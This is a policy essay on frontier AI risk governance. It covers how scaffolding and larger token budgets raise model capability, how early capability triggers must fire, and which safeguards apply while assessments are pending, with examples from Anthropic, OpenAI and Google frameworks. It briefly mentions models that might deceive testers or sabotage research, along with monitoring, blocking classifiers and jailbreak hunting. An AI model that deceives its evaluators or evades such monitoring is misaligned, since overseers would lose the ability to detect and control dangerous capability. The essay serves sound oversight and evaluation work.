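Even a minor scaffolding change can improve results on several kinds of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes one small addition to an agent's prompt that raised average scores in all four set-ups of a puzzle-game benchmark and in seven of eight maze comparisons. The addition did little for command-line tasks and used more computation. Engineers could try many changes of this size during a one-month assessment.

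AI models can now build scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built them for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights did not change. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 across four benchmarks. All 11 configurations of builder models improved on that average, and with the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini outscored the unscaffolded full-sized GPT-5.4 on every benchmark. Progress on new models can therefore make an old snapshot more capable after its training has ended.

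### More computation per task

Testers usually limit how many *tokens* a model may use on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures the computation it uses. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised these limits well above the usual levels. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

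| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
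| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure covers only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. The set-up let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. That is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked, but less realistic for someone who cannot tell which answer is right.

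Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has gained the most from extra computation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had earlier found that it doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that rate.

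A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. One AISI exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the performance of seven models released up to February 2026 rose steadily with each multiplication of the token budget and did not level off.

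Larger token budgets are also affordable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. In that example, an attacker with a fixed sum would gain about five points each time the price of running the model halved, because the same money would buy twice as many tokens.

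In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets raised scores on an offensive security benchmark but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive one.

### Who can improve the scaffolding

The developer is only one of the parties that can make these gains.

| Who has the model | What they can change | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Weights, scaffolding and budgets | Stop training, freeze the scaffolding, restrict use |
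| Customers who use it on the developer's servers | Prompts, outside tools and budgets, and sometimes fine-tuning through the developer's product | Monitor requests, limit features, withdraw the model |
| Anyone with a copy of the weights | Everything, including the safety training | Almost nothing |

Freezing training keeps the weights fixed, but customers can still make the model more capable by connecting it to better tools in their own software. A developer that wants to hold capability steady during an assessment therefore also has to control access, for example by capping how much computation each customer can use.

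Even those controls don't reach anyone who steals the weights or downloads weights that the developer has released openly. These people need computers powerful enough to run the model, but the improvements cost little. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as the original training, and many scaffolds need no fine-tuning. Good scaffolds can also leak. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the scaffolding behind Claude Code became public by accident in March 2026.

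In the invented case from earlier, an automated test crosses its trigger on March 8 and managers decide on April 19. Suppose the developer publishes the weights on March 20, and the assessment then shows the model is over the threshold. If the model ran only on the developer's servers, staff could block dangerous requests or switch it off. Once the weights are public, staff can remove the download page, but copies people have already made will keep working. Publishing a safer version does not help, since anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep using it.

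For open weights, the developer therefore has to finish the confirmatory assessment before release. A company that hosts its model can test again in six months and add safeguards if scaffolding has improved. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name better scaffolding as a reason to update safeguards even when the model itself has not changed. A developer that has released the weights cannot do this, so its original safety margin has to cover every later improvement. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in version 2.2, warning that its tests of safeguards against misuse might be impossible to pass if the weights were public, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily.

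An old open model's weights limit how dangerous it can become, and an attacker may prefer a newer model if one is available. But a developer cannot count on either when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

### Allowing for future scaffolding

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let testers disregard only "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined widely accessible techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also included a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. It said these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

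This standard depends heavily on what counts as "surprising". Given the results above, testers should expect someone to find a scaffold that adds ten points or more on some tasks, and they should not pass a model that would cross the threshold with such a gain. Excluding confidential techniques is also risky, since a leak like the one in March can suddenly make them widely accessible.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for treating elicitation results as a lower bound, because the tests are meant to show that a model's abilities do not exceed some level. An upper bound requires adding a conservative estimate of the gains from better elicitation, which the 2025 framework did not mention. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does refer to "appropriate safety margins". It gives no number, but one example is treating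 a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

Testers can leave a margin by lowering the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Testers can also extrapolate. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected its time-horizon trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions to assess whether the model would still be low-risk, but warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend.

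At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, six months of progress multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. That should overestimate the gain from scaffolding alone, because the trend also includes better training. However, AISI found a larger, sevenfold difference between small and large budgets on cyber tasks. The budget mattered much less on METR's software tasks, where giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary time horizon. Testers therefore need a separate margin for each kind of danger, and they should set it only after running the model with a budget that a serious attacker could afford.

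The effect of a larger budget is the easiest part to forecast. Testers can run the same scaffold at several budgets and see whether the success rate is still rising at the highest one. If it is, the result is a lower bound, and the slope roughly indicates how much the next doubling would add. AISI is developing ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones but still lists this as an open question. A flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because McFadyen and colleagues note that it may instead reflect a time limit or a poor scaffold.

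The gains from new scaffold designs are much harder to predict. Gundlach and colleagues did not have enough data over time to say how quickly scaffolds have improved or how much room is left. They also found that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another, so the average gain from past models is a poor guide to the next one. Developers could get better evidence by retesting old model snapshots every few months on the same tasks with the latest scaffolds. Any rise in scores beyond chance would show how much margin the original assessment should have left for later improvement. Until someone publishes such a record, a forecast for the next few months is an informed guess, and a forecast for the years in which people may use open weights is little better than speculation.

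## How long confirmation takes and how early a trigger must fire

If a model keeps improving during an assessment, its developer can shorten the assessment or set the trigger further below the capability threshold so that it fires earlier. Shorter assessments miss more, and earlier triggers lead testers to study more models that turn out to be harmless. The necessary distance between trigger and threshold depends mainly on how long confirmation takes.

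### Stated and actual durations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest target, a decision "ideally" within about a month of the trigger. This target was not a deadline, and it excluded the time needed to upgrade safeguards after a bad result.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the general practice of the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as of April 2025. Comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. A *bottleneck assessment* of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. It tests for particular skills that experts think stand between an attacker and serious harm, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Testers run more automated tests, then manual ones, analyze the results and ask experts to review them. Sometimes they go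 back to improve the elicitation.

That estimate counts time from when the testers receive the version they will study, and it grows if the first findings need deeper investigation or more experts. It may also be too low for current models, because a model that can work on a task for many hours needs tests that last as long.

Human uplift studies take longer. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary resources, such as the internet, and compare how well the groups perform a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. The studies need enough participants to detect a difference, random assignment and, ideally, several independent trials. The Frontier Model Forum calls them "extremely resource intensive" and gives no typical length. It suggests developers might run them periodically to measure the general level of risk, and apply the results to representative models. A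 study would then no longer fall within the assessment interval, but its participants would have used an older and probably weaker model than the one that crossed the trigger.

Even a long study covers only part of what a threshold describes. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined its first weapons threshold by what attackers could achieve with funding and up to a year to work. Testers can't observe a year of work in a one-month assessment, so they have to use shorter tasks and judge what success on them would mean for someone with more time.

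Outside experts add their own delays. Under version 3.4, Anthropic asks external reviewers of a Risk Report to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. For that review, they get the report and some answers to follow-up questions, not access to the model. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their 2026 study of how fast the company's research was speeding up, a broader question than whether one model has crossed a threshold.

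| Work | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated comparison with older models (Frontier Model Forum) | Days | Running and comparing benchmarks |
| Bottleneck assessment near a threshold (Frontier Model Forum) | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer | Receipt of the test version to findings |
| Comprehensive assessment under version 2.2 (Anthropic) | About a month, as an aim | Trigger to decision |
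| OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities | 25 days | Public warning to conclusion |
| External review of a Risk Report (Anthropic) | 30 days, as a request | Receipt of the report to published comments |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Eleven weeks | Time spent at the company |

These periods measure different things, so their average would mean little. A month is a reasonable guess for a thorough assessment by a developer that has prepared for it. A study that requires recruiting people or giving outsiders deep access could take much longer.

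### Deriving the margin

Suppose testers measure capability on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is a step of the same size. Steady exponential growth is then a straight line, and five quantities determine how early a trigger must fire:

- **T** is the capability threshold.
- **g** is the growth rate, or how far the model moves up the scale in a given time.
- **S** is the time between checks.
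- **L** is the time from the check that crosses the trigger until the safeguards are working.
- **m** is the error allowance, or how far the model's real ability may lie above the measured level.

Call the trigger level R. The worst case unfolds as follows:

1. At one check, the model scores just below R, so there is no alarm. Its real ability could be as high as R + m.
2. The developer continues training until the next check, which does raise the alarm. The model's real ability may now be R + m + gS.
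3. Testers study the model, managers decide, and engineers install the safeguards. By the time they finish, the model may have reached R + m + g(S + L).
4. The safeguards are in time only if this level is no higher than T.

The trigger must therefore satisfy

**R ≤ T − g(S + L) − m**

The safety margin is the distance from R to T, so it has to be at least g(S + L) + m.

The developer should use the growth rate of the dangerous skill, not of general ability. The estimate should be cautiously high, because an average rate will be too low about half the time.

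L starts before the assessment interval and ends after it. In the earlier hypothetical case, the assessment interval was six weeks, but L was ten. It also included the week between the snapshot and the trigger, and the three weeks between the decision and the last safeguard being in place, because training could continue during both. A developer that plans only for the time its testers need will set the trigger too high.

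The error allowance covers chance variation in scores, poor elicitation and any scaffolding that outsiders might add later.

The second stage needs a margin too. If the confirmatory assessment clears a model that is only just below T, the model may cross the threshold before anyone assesses it again. Testers should clear a model only if its measured ability would still be below T after adding the possible error and the growth expected before the next result is available and any necessary safeguards are in place. The forecasts that Anthropic required in version 2.2 of its policy served this purpose. For a model barely below the threshold, the policy also let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready.

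### A worked example

Effective compute is a convenient example because it is already a multiple of training compute. Adding distances on the logarithmic scale means multiplying these factors. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates a baseline year of progress with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together increase effective compute ninefold. If the rate of progress doubled, one year would bring two years' worth of growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

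Version 2.2 contained a third figure, Anthropic's rough estimate that effective compute for the most capable models had grown by a factor of 35 a year from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic multiplied yearly factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training, the last of which was an informal estimate. Without post-training, growth would be about 12 times a year, much closer to the illustrative baseline. Since developers can continue post-training during an assessment, a safety margin has to allow for it.

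| Yearly rise in effective compute | Rise in one month | Rise in three months | Rise in six months | Time to rise fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.20 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 35 times | 1.34 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 4.7 months |
| 81 times | 1.44 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3.8 months |

A fourfold margin therefore covers about 7.6 months at the baseline rate and 3.8 months at the doubled rate, with no allowance for error. All of S and L have to fit into that time.

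Suppose the developer checks every three months, L is the ten weeks from the invented case, and the model's real ability could correspond to 1.5 times as much effective compute as its test results suggest. At the baseline rate, effective compute grows 2.6 times during S and L. Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for error gives a margin of about four, so the trigger should fire when the model has a quarter of the effective compute expected at the threshold. At the doubled rate, effective compute grows 7 times and the margin is more than 10, so the trigger should fire at about a tenth of the threshold. Doubling the rate of progress squares the growth factor, so a margin that was large enough one year may be far too small the next.

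More frequent checks help most when growth is fast. If automated tests ran continuously, S would be close to zero, and the margin in this example would fall from 4 to 2.3 at the baseline rate and from more than 10 to 3.5 at the doubled rate. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun building dashboards that track such indicators in real time, although this was not yet established practice in 2025.

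If the developer checks after every fourfold rise in effective compute, rather than on fixed dates, faster progress makes the checks more frequent but doesn't change the growth between them. Growth during L still increases, because testers, managers and engineers need the same number of weeks. With an L of one month, the margin before any allowance for error is 4.8 at the baseline rate and 5.8 at the doubled rate. With an L of ten weeks, it is 6.1 and 9.3.

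These numbers are illustrative and don't measure how fast any model improves. Anthropic chose 9 and 81 to explain a definition, and the yearly rate describes successive leading models, while a single model may change faster or slower after its snapshot. No one knows exactly how much effective compute corresponds to a dangerous skill. The measured growth rates described earlier are better inputs where a developer has them, but they also show that progress can come in jumps. The largest jump in Epoch AI's record equaled five months of average growth. Adding a jump of that size to the steady growth in the example would require raising the baseline margin from four to about ten.

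### Speed and quality

A longer assessment increases L, but it can also reduce the error allowance, m, because testers have more time to find out what the model can do. At these illustrative rates, capability grows by a factor of 1.2 or 1.44 during an extra month of testing. The extra month is worthwhile if it would reduce m by a larger factor.

Anthropic faced this choice in 2024. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's original policy, which required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and another every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and had produced better evaluations. The new policy clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months, to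 avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's changelog, testing every three months had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

The three days made little difference, because effective compute rises by less than 2% in that time at the baseline rate and by less than 4% at the doubled rate. Almost any real improvement in elicitation would outweigh this growth. If testers had stopped on time with a weak set of prompts, they would have known less about the model.

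Extending the time between thorough assessments from three months to six raises the growth between them from 1.7 times to 3 times at the baseline rate, and from 3 times to 9 times at the doubled rate. Better elicitation can still justify the longer cycle, since the gains that Davidson and colleagues found from such enhancements were often larger, but only if teams use the extra months to improve their tests. A six-month cycle may be sensible while a model is far from a dangerous threshold, but it may become reckless as the model gets closer, because less growth is then enough to cross it.

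The three-month and six-month intervals also start and end at different points. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reads the old rule as requiring each round to finish within three months of the end of the previous one. That is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take, and the commenter thinks it probably caused the overrun. On this reading, the new rule sets when an assessment should start. If it starts after six months and takes another month, seven months can pass between results instead of three. At the baseline rate, that means 3.6-fold growth instead of 1.7-fold. The post objects that Anthropic promised only to test "routinely", and argues for a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

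The two-stage design eases part of this conflict. Testers can often run checks that need few resources, which keeps S short, and still take their time over the confirmatory assessment. They can also shorten L by doing some of the work before the trigger fires, without cutting any tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends arranging reliable model access and enough computing power in advance, and keeping versions of models that rarely refuse requests. Signing contracts with outside experts beforehand would save more time.

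Developers can save the most time on safeguards, because they can build many of them without waiting for a test result. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to meet or nearly meet its next security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks. If that work is finished when the trigger fires, L is only slightly longer than the assessment. In the invented case, this would cut L from ten weeks to seven.

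### Margins in practice

Google's alert thresholds are based on a similar calculation, though Google gives no number for the margin. They allow for growth during S, since they are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next assessment. But their definition in both version 2.0 (February 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's framework omits the time needed to complete an assessment and apply safeguards, so readers can't tell how much of L the thresholds cover.

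Growth during the assessment may matter little for some dangers. If a company does not release a model until its safeguards are ready, that growth does not give ordinary criminals access to a dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, so developers can deal with it shortly before launch. But a model that can act autonomously or deceive its testers may be dangerous inside the company, and a model that would be valuable to a sophisticated attacker is a target for theft as soon as its weights exist. For dangers that arise before release, the margin has to cover all of L.

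S is also hard to determine in Google's current framework. In version 2.0, Google described evaluating the most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.1 ties full assessments to releases and material changes, so the time until the next one depends on the release schedule, and Google has to predict both that schedule and the growth rate. If progress makes the margin inadequate, Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. Those are the right remedies because they shorten S or lower R, but Google does not say what rate of progress would require them.

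Under Anthropic's first policy, test developers were to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level at which a test would trigger a warning and the level of danger. The policy also called for a new test after every fourfold increase. Growth between tests could therefore use up a factor of four, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Effective compute grows that much in 2.2 months at the baseline rate and in 1.1 months at the doubled rate. The remaining buffer could have covered a one-month assessment, but ten weeks for testing and safeguards would have used it up even at the baseline rate.

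Showing that a test provides a sixfold buffer is also harder than setting one. Testers need evidence that a model with six times as much effective compute would still be below the threshold. They could test a series of smaller models, plot their scores against effective compute and extend the curve. This works only if the scores rise smoothly, and they may not, because a single missing ability can keep them at zero.

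In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict the distance with confidence, so it relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The policy it adopted that month replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. According to the changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a developer should require.

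Anthropic was right that a precise number would have suggested more knowledge than it had, but dropping the number made it harder for outsiders to notice when the margin had become too small. Anthropic could have published a rough range, with the growth rate and durations behind it, and revised it as any of these changed. Its uncertainty about the size of the margin was also a reason to make the margin larger.

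A developer that can't reliably estimate danger from effective compute can use an easier task as the trigger. Anthropic did this with its check for two-to-eight-hour software tasks, which it placed well before the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Going from two-hour to eight-hour tasks takes two doublings, or about eight months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every four months, so the warning time could vary by that much depending on where in the range the trigger fires.

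Developers can also measure past margins after a model crosses a threshold by running the original trigger test on saved versions of its predecessors. This shows when the trigger would have fired, so they can compare the actual warning time with S and L. A few such cases would not establish how the next skill will develop, but they would be better evidence than a number chosen in advance.

### What an early trigger costs

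An early trigger causes two kinds of unnecessary assessment. In some cases, a noisy test overstates the model's capability. In others, the score is accurate but the model is still months from the threshold, because the margin is meant to make the trigger fire early.

A developer can estimate how large the error allowance, m, must be to protect against noise. Suppose the test results, expressed in effective compute, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.3. Then m must be a factor of about 1.5 to keep the chance of underestimating a model by more than m to 5%, and about 1.8 to keep it to 1%. Moving from 5% to 1% makes the alarm come about one month earlier at the baseline rate. The calculation covers only random error. If every tester uses the same poor scaffold, all their results will be too low, and the spread of the results will not show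 it.

The further below the threshold a trigger is set, the more often testers may have to repeat the assessment. With the fourfold margin from the worked example, a model growing at the baseline rate takes about seven and a half months to go from the trigger to the threshold. If the developer checks every three months and every alarm leads to a full study, testers will carry out two or three studies before the model is dangerous. A developer preparing for the doubled rate would use a margin of more than tenfold. If growth then stays at the baseline, the model takes almost 13 months to reach the threshold, and testers will complete four or five studies. At six weeks each, these would take up nearly half of the team's time for a single risk area.

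This work can undermine the assessments it is supposed to support. If alarms arrive faster than testers can handle them, models have to wait, which lengthens L. A longer L requires a larger margin, which produces still more alarms. Testers may shorten each study to keep up, but this increases m and has the same effect. Managers who have seen four alarms go unconfirmed may also pay less attention to the fifth. Anthropic's complaint about its three-month cycle shows that frequent testing can leave less time for better testing even without such a queue.

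The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss would do. If a missed crossing would do 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary assessment, and the assessment would reliably catch a crossing, then it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above 0.5%. The Frontier Model Forum likewise accepts that developers may study more models than necessary. It also thinks developers can accept modest improvements without an in-depth study if a model is so far from a threshold that even a large measurement error would not matter. It warns that near a threshold, a small rise in benchmark scores could reflect meaningful progress toward danger.

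Developers can reduce the work by making the second study narrower than the first. If a model failed because it could not complete two steps, testers can start with those steps after the next alarm and repeat the rest only if the model now succeeds. They should still check occasionally for a new route that avoids both steps.

Moving the alert threshold closer to the critical level is riskier. Under version 2.0, if a model set off an alarm while still quite far from the critical level, Google could add further assessment processes. Under version 3.1, it can update the alert threshold instead. Raising the threshold is justified if closer study shows that the original test overstated the model's ability. But if the study shows only that the model has not yet reached the critical level, the alarm came early as it was meant to, and raising the threshold reduces the warning time.

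After several such alarms, installing the stronger safeguards may take less effort than repeatedly showing that the model does not need them yet. Testers could then stop checking for that threshold and set the next trigger below the next threshold. But the company would have slower releases, blocked requests and tighter security for its staff, possibly months before the model needed the stronger safeguards.

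## Safeguards while the result is pending

However early a trigger fires, the model still exists during the weeks of the confirmatory assessment, and staff, customers or thieves may be using it. The developer needs a default for that time, meaning a rule for how to treat the model while nobody knows whether the alarm was right. It has three options:

1. Carry on as before until the assessment confirms that the model is over the capability threshold.
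2. Treat the model as over the threshold, with all the safeguards this requires, until the assessment rules that out.
3. Add partial measures in proportion to the evidence, and tighten or relax them as results come in.

### What each default costs

Suppose a model over the threshold, with no extra safeguards, does 100 units of expected harm a week. Full safeguards prevent 95% of that harm but cause 10 units of losses a week through blocked requests, slower work and staff time, whether or not the model needs them. Partial measures prevent 70% of the harm and cause 2 units of losses. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, the expected weekly total of harm and losses is 100p with no extra safeguards, 2 + 30p with partial measures and 10 + 5p with full safeguards.

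| Chance that the alarm is right | Carry on | Partial measures | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| 21% | 21.0 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |

Carrying on has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 3%, partial measures have the lowest between 3% and 32%, and full safeguards have the lowest above 32%. The 21% row matches the invented case at the start, in which 5 of 24 flagged versions were dangerous. A developer that knew only that rate would choose partial measures.

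The best choice depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the weekly harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, carrying on has the lowest expected loss only when the probability that the alarm is real is below 0.3%, and full safeguards have the lowest expected loss from about 3%. Estimates of the harm from a biological attack are probably uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so a developer facing that danger has good reason to apply full safeguards even when the alarm is probably false.

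If weekly costs are constant, the length of the assessment affects which option is best only when there are set-up costs. Suppose engineers must spend 30 units building the full safeguards. Over a six-week assessment, this adds 5 units a week to the cost of full safeguards, and partial measures stay cheapest until p reaches 52%. Over two weeks, it adds 15 units a week, and the threshold for p rises to 92%. A developer that has already built the safeguards, or will soon need them for another model, can ignore most of this cost.

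The chance that the model is over the threshold can also rise during the assessment. Partial measures are the cheapest option when p is 21%, but if training continues and p rises to 40%, they cost 14 units a week and full safeguards cost 12. A developer that chooses partial measures therefore has to reconsider them whenever the model or the evidence changes, and should decide in advance which results would lead to stronger measures.

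Counting harm week by week understates harms that last. A filter that staff switch on in week three protects against misuse from then on, but if someone steals the weights in week two, they can use them for years. Developers should therefore strengthen security sooner than a calculation like this one suggests. They also have an incentive to carry on for too long, because they pay for the safeguards while the public would suffer most of the harm. This is a reason to commit to a default before any warning is triggered.

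### The interim measures in Anthropic's version 2.2

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models had to meet ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights by most non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a plan for when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not yet put in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would impose stronger restrictions.

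| Measure | How it would work | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking responses | The system withholds the model's answers to some requests | It blocks some legitimate work too |
| Substituting a weaker model in one domain | A less capable model answers in the dangerous subject area, and the new model handles everything else | Honest researchers in that area get worse answers, and the system has to recognize the subject |
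| More sensitive monitoring | Automated monitors flag less suspicious activity than before | Staff have more false alarms to review |
| Isolated storage of weights | Anthropic keeps the weights on a single-purpose network, cut off from others, that meets the ASL-3 standard | Staff find it harder to work with the model |
| Withdrawal, as a last resort | Anthropic replaces the released model with one below the threshold until it can meet the deployment standard, or deletes the weights if it cannot secure them | Customers lose the model, and deletion may be permanent |

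Anthropic required these measures to give the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard they stood in for, so they were not partial in the sense of the third default. If several options met that test, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. The executives also had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic expected to need withdrawal or deletion only rarely, because quicker protections were available.

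Assurance equal to ASL-3 is a high standard for safeguards put together quickly. Blocking could plausibly meet it, because a crude filter that refuses every question about dangerous viruses may be safer than a precise one, though much more annoying for users. It's less plausible that monitoring alone could, since an alert sent to staff after a conversation has ended comes too late to stop the answer.

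All of this began only once Anthropic had judged that the model required ASL-3 safeguards. The policy was less clear about the month or so between the trigger and that judgment. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model if it was far enough below the thresholds or already had the right safeguards. A literal reading would have stopped Anthropic from even storing a new model while testing it, which can't have been the intention. Applying the rule more strictly to deployment than to storage would at least have kept a new model from customers until the decision.

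Models already in use were a harder case because the preliminary assessment also applied to them. Six months of better prompts and scaffolding could make a full assessment necessary for a model that customers were using every day. The policy had no specific measure for the weeks that assessment would take. Anthropic could have added a short rule requiring, for example, tighter security for the weights and no wider access from the trigger until the decision.

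### What replaced them in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies on permanent protections and published analysis instead. For chemical and biological weapons of known kinds, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. A new model should then have these protections from the start, with no unprotected period. For new kinds of weapons, the company plans to apply protections that are at least as strong to more uses of its models.

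For automated AI research and sabotage by AI systems, the plans consist mainly of monitoring, detailed logs of development work, alignment assessments and Risk Reports. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. As in version 2.2, the weakness is that the 30 days begin with Anthropic's determination, and staff may have been using the model for some time before that. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to use the model internally was reasonable, but this review comes after the risk has been taken.

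Some safeguards apply in the meantime. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use, and classifiers that can block a model's actions. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, even temporary ones. It can choose to delay a model at any time, but its commitment to delay applies only in certain competitive situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

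Anthropic made the change because it was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. An interim measure that lasts until confirmation may therefore last indefinitely, so it makes sense to build protections for permanent use.

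The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The new default is at least as cautious as the old one for biological weapons, but for automated research much more depends on the judgment of Anthropic's executives, and outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company should have acted.

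### Full safeguards without a confirmed crossing

Anthropic first applied the second default when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decision to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far enough below the first weapons threshold for ASL-2 but had improved on some tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not the assessment was finished. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them.

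Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out. It noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 had made smaller gains and did not approach the threshold.

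The new protections covered both misuse and theft:

- Separate language models, called classifiers, read requests and answers as they passed and blocked a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons.
- Other monitors checked conversations afterward, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find *universal jailbreaks*, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses.
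- Two people had to authorize access to the weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

Anthropic could do all this at launch because it had started early, so it didn't need an interim substitute, and the gap in its policy didn't matter for this model. It kept testing and said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 was found to be below the threshold. It also confirmed that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4.

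OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level, and its test results were mixed.

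| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | The best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Ten biology questions that depend on a thorough literature search | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |
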